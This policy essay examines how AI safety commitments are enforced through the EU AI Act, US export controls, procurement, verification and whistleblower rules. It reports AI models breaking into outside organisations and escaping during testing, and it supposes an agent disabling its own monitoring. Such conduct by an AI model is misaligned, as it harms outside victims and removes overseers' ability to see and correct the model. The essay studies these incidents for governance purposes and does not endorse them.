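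The Seoul commitments of 2024 called for companies to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by late 2025, when researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had set no numerical limit on risk and had not specified which capabilities would make them pause development, although the commitments called for such thresholds. The scores don't cover whether companies follow their frameworks, which is harder to assess because often only their own staff know.

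In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released another voluntary text, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, mostly welcomes it as a step towards industry self-regulation. The 2023 promises had no monitoring, so the new text will improve on them only if the companies publish evidence that outsiders can check.

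### Contracts and market access

A government can enforce a safety norm by refusing to buy from companies that ignore it. The American government has used its purchasing power for nearly the opposite purpose. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to restrict the uses of its models, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that orders an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, Tanner and colleagues report. A company that forbids an intelligence agency from searching citizens' conversations could lose its contract. Procurement supports the buyer's aims, so it helps safety or rights only when the contract requires them.

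Governments can use market access to influence companies that don't sell to them. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating the social network X after sexually explicit fakes made with its chatbot, Grok, appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok from producing sexualised content, and California's attorney general sent a formal demand to Grok's developer, xAI. Just Security, an American website on law and policy, reports that xAI then blocked sexualised deepfakes only in places where they were illegal.

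This pressure protected people in some countries but not in others. Country-by-country compliance would barely work for more dangerous capabilities. If a developer blocked help with cyberattacks only for users in Brazil, a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a Brazilian hospital.

### How the EU AI Act turns promises into duties

The EU's AI Act makes several of the Hiroshima and Seoul promises compulsory for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. These companies must all document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Those harms include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and "threats to fundamental rights", according to the European Commission's *Commission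 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a detailed way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

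The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

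The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Euronews reported that both companies had already handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it was still assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

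The Commission may struggle to win such a case because the Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act goes that far. If it does not, it fails to cover the kind of accident that most alarmed governments in 2026. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if a company later sold the same model in the EU.

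The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. The Act mostly defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or damage to property, so a security breach that damages nothing physical might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes this as a workaround, and a court could decide that the Act does not support it.

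Enforcement also requires staff and a willingness to withstand political pressure. The AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will shape how it works for years. If she is right, a long hesitation over OpenAI and Anthropic would do lasting damage.

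California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 takes a lighter approach. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and on public bodies to verify their claims. The law turns a Seoul-style promise into a legal duty, but a company can make that duty easy to meet by writing a vague framework.

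### Impact assessments and complaints

EU legislators postponed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, including many that welfare offices use, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they postponed the rules to 2 August 2028.

The delayed duties include the fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27. It applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, and to banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. For example, before a welfare office first uses a model to select claims for fraud checks, officials must describe how, how often and for how long they will use it, and whom it could affect. They must also identify likely harms, explain how staff will supervise the model, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including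 how people can complain. They then send the results to a national regulator.

Unlike HUDERIA, this assessment will be compulsory. But the regulator doesn't have to approve it before the office switches the model on, and Article 27 doesn't require officials to consult claimants. The duty falls on whoever uses a high-risk system, not on the developer of a general-purpose model.

People can already complain to the AI Office about the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that built its underlying model. Firms that build products on another company's model can complain about that company through a separate channel. Complaints about most other systems, including the welfare office's, go to national regulators. People who complain to the AI Office must identify themselves unless they use its whistleblower tool, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint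 routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint may lead to an investigation or a fine, but a woman who wrongly lost her benefits would have to use other laws to get compensation.

### The order that switched off two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models, which led to the shutdown just before the Évian summit.

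Export controls usually stop goods or technology from leaving a country. Under American rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export, which may explain why the order covered Anthropic's employees. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it could comply only by switching the models off.

War on the Rocks describes a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US treasury secretary. According to Anthropic, the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". It's still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that the government also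 asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month.

No other enforcement measure described here has worked as fast. If the weakness was serious, even a day's delay could have mattered. The Commission took months just to ask its questions, but it has to follow a procedure. Under rules in force since 10 August, a company facing a fine can see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

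The Commerce Department restored access on 1 July, after 19 days in which any hospital in Lyon or bank in Tokyo that relied on these models had to manage without them. The United States hadn't published a standard that the models had failed, so nobody abroad could tell what would restore access. Allies learned that neither their alliance with the United States nor a contract with an American company guaranteed access. Countries can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier or running an open-weight model on their own computers, although the second supplier may also be American and the open model may have weaker safeguards.

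### What could an inspector check?

Export controls depend on one government's judgement, so they can't reassure two rivals that each is keeping an agreement. That would take verification, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unable to agree without it. In principle, an inspector could check how much computing power a developer uses, what its safety tests found, and which incidents it recorded.

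Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a treaty requires notice of any training run above 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and works at 40% of capacity, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to reach the limit, and 10,000 chips need about 290. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and sees their activity logs once a month can tell whether the site could have crossed the limit. The developer might split the run between several sites, so inspectors would also need sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips. Like the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, the limit would become less meaningful as developers found other ways to improve their models.

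To verify test results, the inspector has to know that the developer tested the same model it released, which a digital fingerprint of the model's files can show. The inspector could then repeat a sample of the tests. Privacy-preserving computation could allow this without the developer handing over its model or the inspector revealing the questions. A computer runs the agreed check inside a sealed system and releases only the result, such as "passed" or "failed".

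Incident records are much harder to verify, since a company can leave an incident out. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken in. If an agent had only disabled its monitoring inside OpenAI's own data centre, there would have been no outside victim to report it. Inspectors would depend on complete logs or an employee willing to talk.

Rules on AI weapons would be even harder to enforce. Harack and colleagues expect severe political barriers to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. Trump and Xi reportedly made a pledge in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, but it would be very difficult to check because an army could change a drone's software minutes after an inspector left.

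War on the Rocks compares AI with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easier to find than a fermenter, but it can also be used for either harmless or dangerous work. To tell which, inspectors would have to look at what the chips are running, and that may be a company's most valuable secret.

### Who would send the inspectors?

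No existing international body has the authority to enforce shared AI safety norms. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported in March 2026 on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design, but it cannot force a company in San Francisco to share its test results, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out.

Several authors therefore propose new ways to enforce shared norms. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier models, and that others can verify, report on and independently audit those limits. Their argument is most convincing for computing power and test results, which an auditor can measure. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, would create a dedicated AI institution like the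 International Atomic Energy Agency. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI, on the grounds that rules written by democracies alone are unlikely to be accepted as legitimate.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is a reason to expect only modest results from a similar agency for AI. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments later gave the agency wider powers, but only in countries that accept them. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. An AI agency could therefore expose a breach by either country but couldn't count on the Council to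 punish it. Exposure would still be valuable, because the other country could then stop complying too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes halting work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper acknowledges drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information through verification, and "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but argues that racing ahead is more dangerous.

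### What enforcement costs

Strict enforcement can make companies watch their users more closely. The EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Office's requests to developers cover "monitoring how models are used", as Constantin reports. A company might be fined hundreds of millions of euros for missing one dangerous user but may lose nothing for wrongly flagging a thousand harmless ones. So in the earlier example of scanning 100 million conversations, it would have good reason to choose the broad detector with 100,000 false flags. European data-protection law partly offsets this incentive, with fines of up to 4% of turnover for serious breaches of privacy, but many countries have no comparable law.

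Enforcement also creates secrets, which can include a government's reasons for acting as well as ways around a model's safeguards. Trump's order of 2 June set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. When officials restrict a model on classified grounds, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is a real danger or a political dispute, particularly if the company has recently argued with the government about how its products should be used.

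Open-weight models come under the most pressure, because nobody can recall them. If regulators held developers responsible for everything people did with a model, many universities and small firms would stop releasing models. That would hurt countries that want an open model as a backup. The Paris signatories' declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, acknowledges both the danger of removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (editing the model so that it no longer refuses), and the benefits of open models for research and safety.

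American courts may limit the US government's power to restrict open models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that restricting the release of such models would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on expression before publication, which US courts rarely allow. But they also think the Constitution probably does not protect model weights themselves, so the outcome is hard to predict. A rule that applied only to models that had failed a test for specific severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would have a better chance in court than a general licensing requirement and would intrude less on everyone else.

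### Would the safeguards work?

Reformers mostly propose independent review, a right to complain and protection for whistleblowers. How well these work depends on who is abusing the system.

| Problem | Independent review | Right to complain | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company hides a failed safety test | Helps if reviewers choose the tests and can publish results | Little use, because the people at risk don't know | Often the best chance of exposure |
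| A company sends an innocent user's conversation to the police | Can measure how often this happens | Works only if someone tells the user | Helps if the law covers privacy abuses |
| A government withdraws a model for political reasons | Helps if a court can see the evidence | Open to the company, rarely to foreign users | Must cover officials too |

Independent review is weak if the company under review controls it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The same question applies to any developer that picks its evaluators, sets the length of their access and decides whether to invite them back. The EU's arrangement is better because the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model, and the company must give them access. The Paris signatories promised less, since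 developers support outside evaluation only where they find it appropriate.

Whistleblowers can reveal what reviewers don't know to ask about. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends that employees of frontier AI companies be able to report dangers to suitable government offices without fear of retaliation. California's law partly does this, but its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their reports must concern a breach of that law or a danger of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who learns that her company gives protesters' conversations to the police would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reasonably believes this is illegal, but it may be legal. The EU's whistleblower tool is open to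 more people, including anyone with a professional connection to the developer.

These protections help least when a government is the abuser, because the whistleblower's report may go to a colleague of the official who gave the order. A court can do more. Legislators could require any emergency order against a model to expire after 14 days unless a judge confirms it. The judge would see the classified evidence, and users at home and abroad would get a public summary of the reasons. Under such a rule, the government would have had to justify its order against Anthropic's models to a judge five days before it lifted the order.
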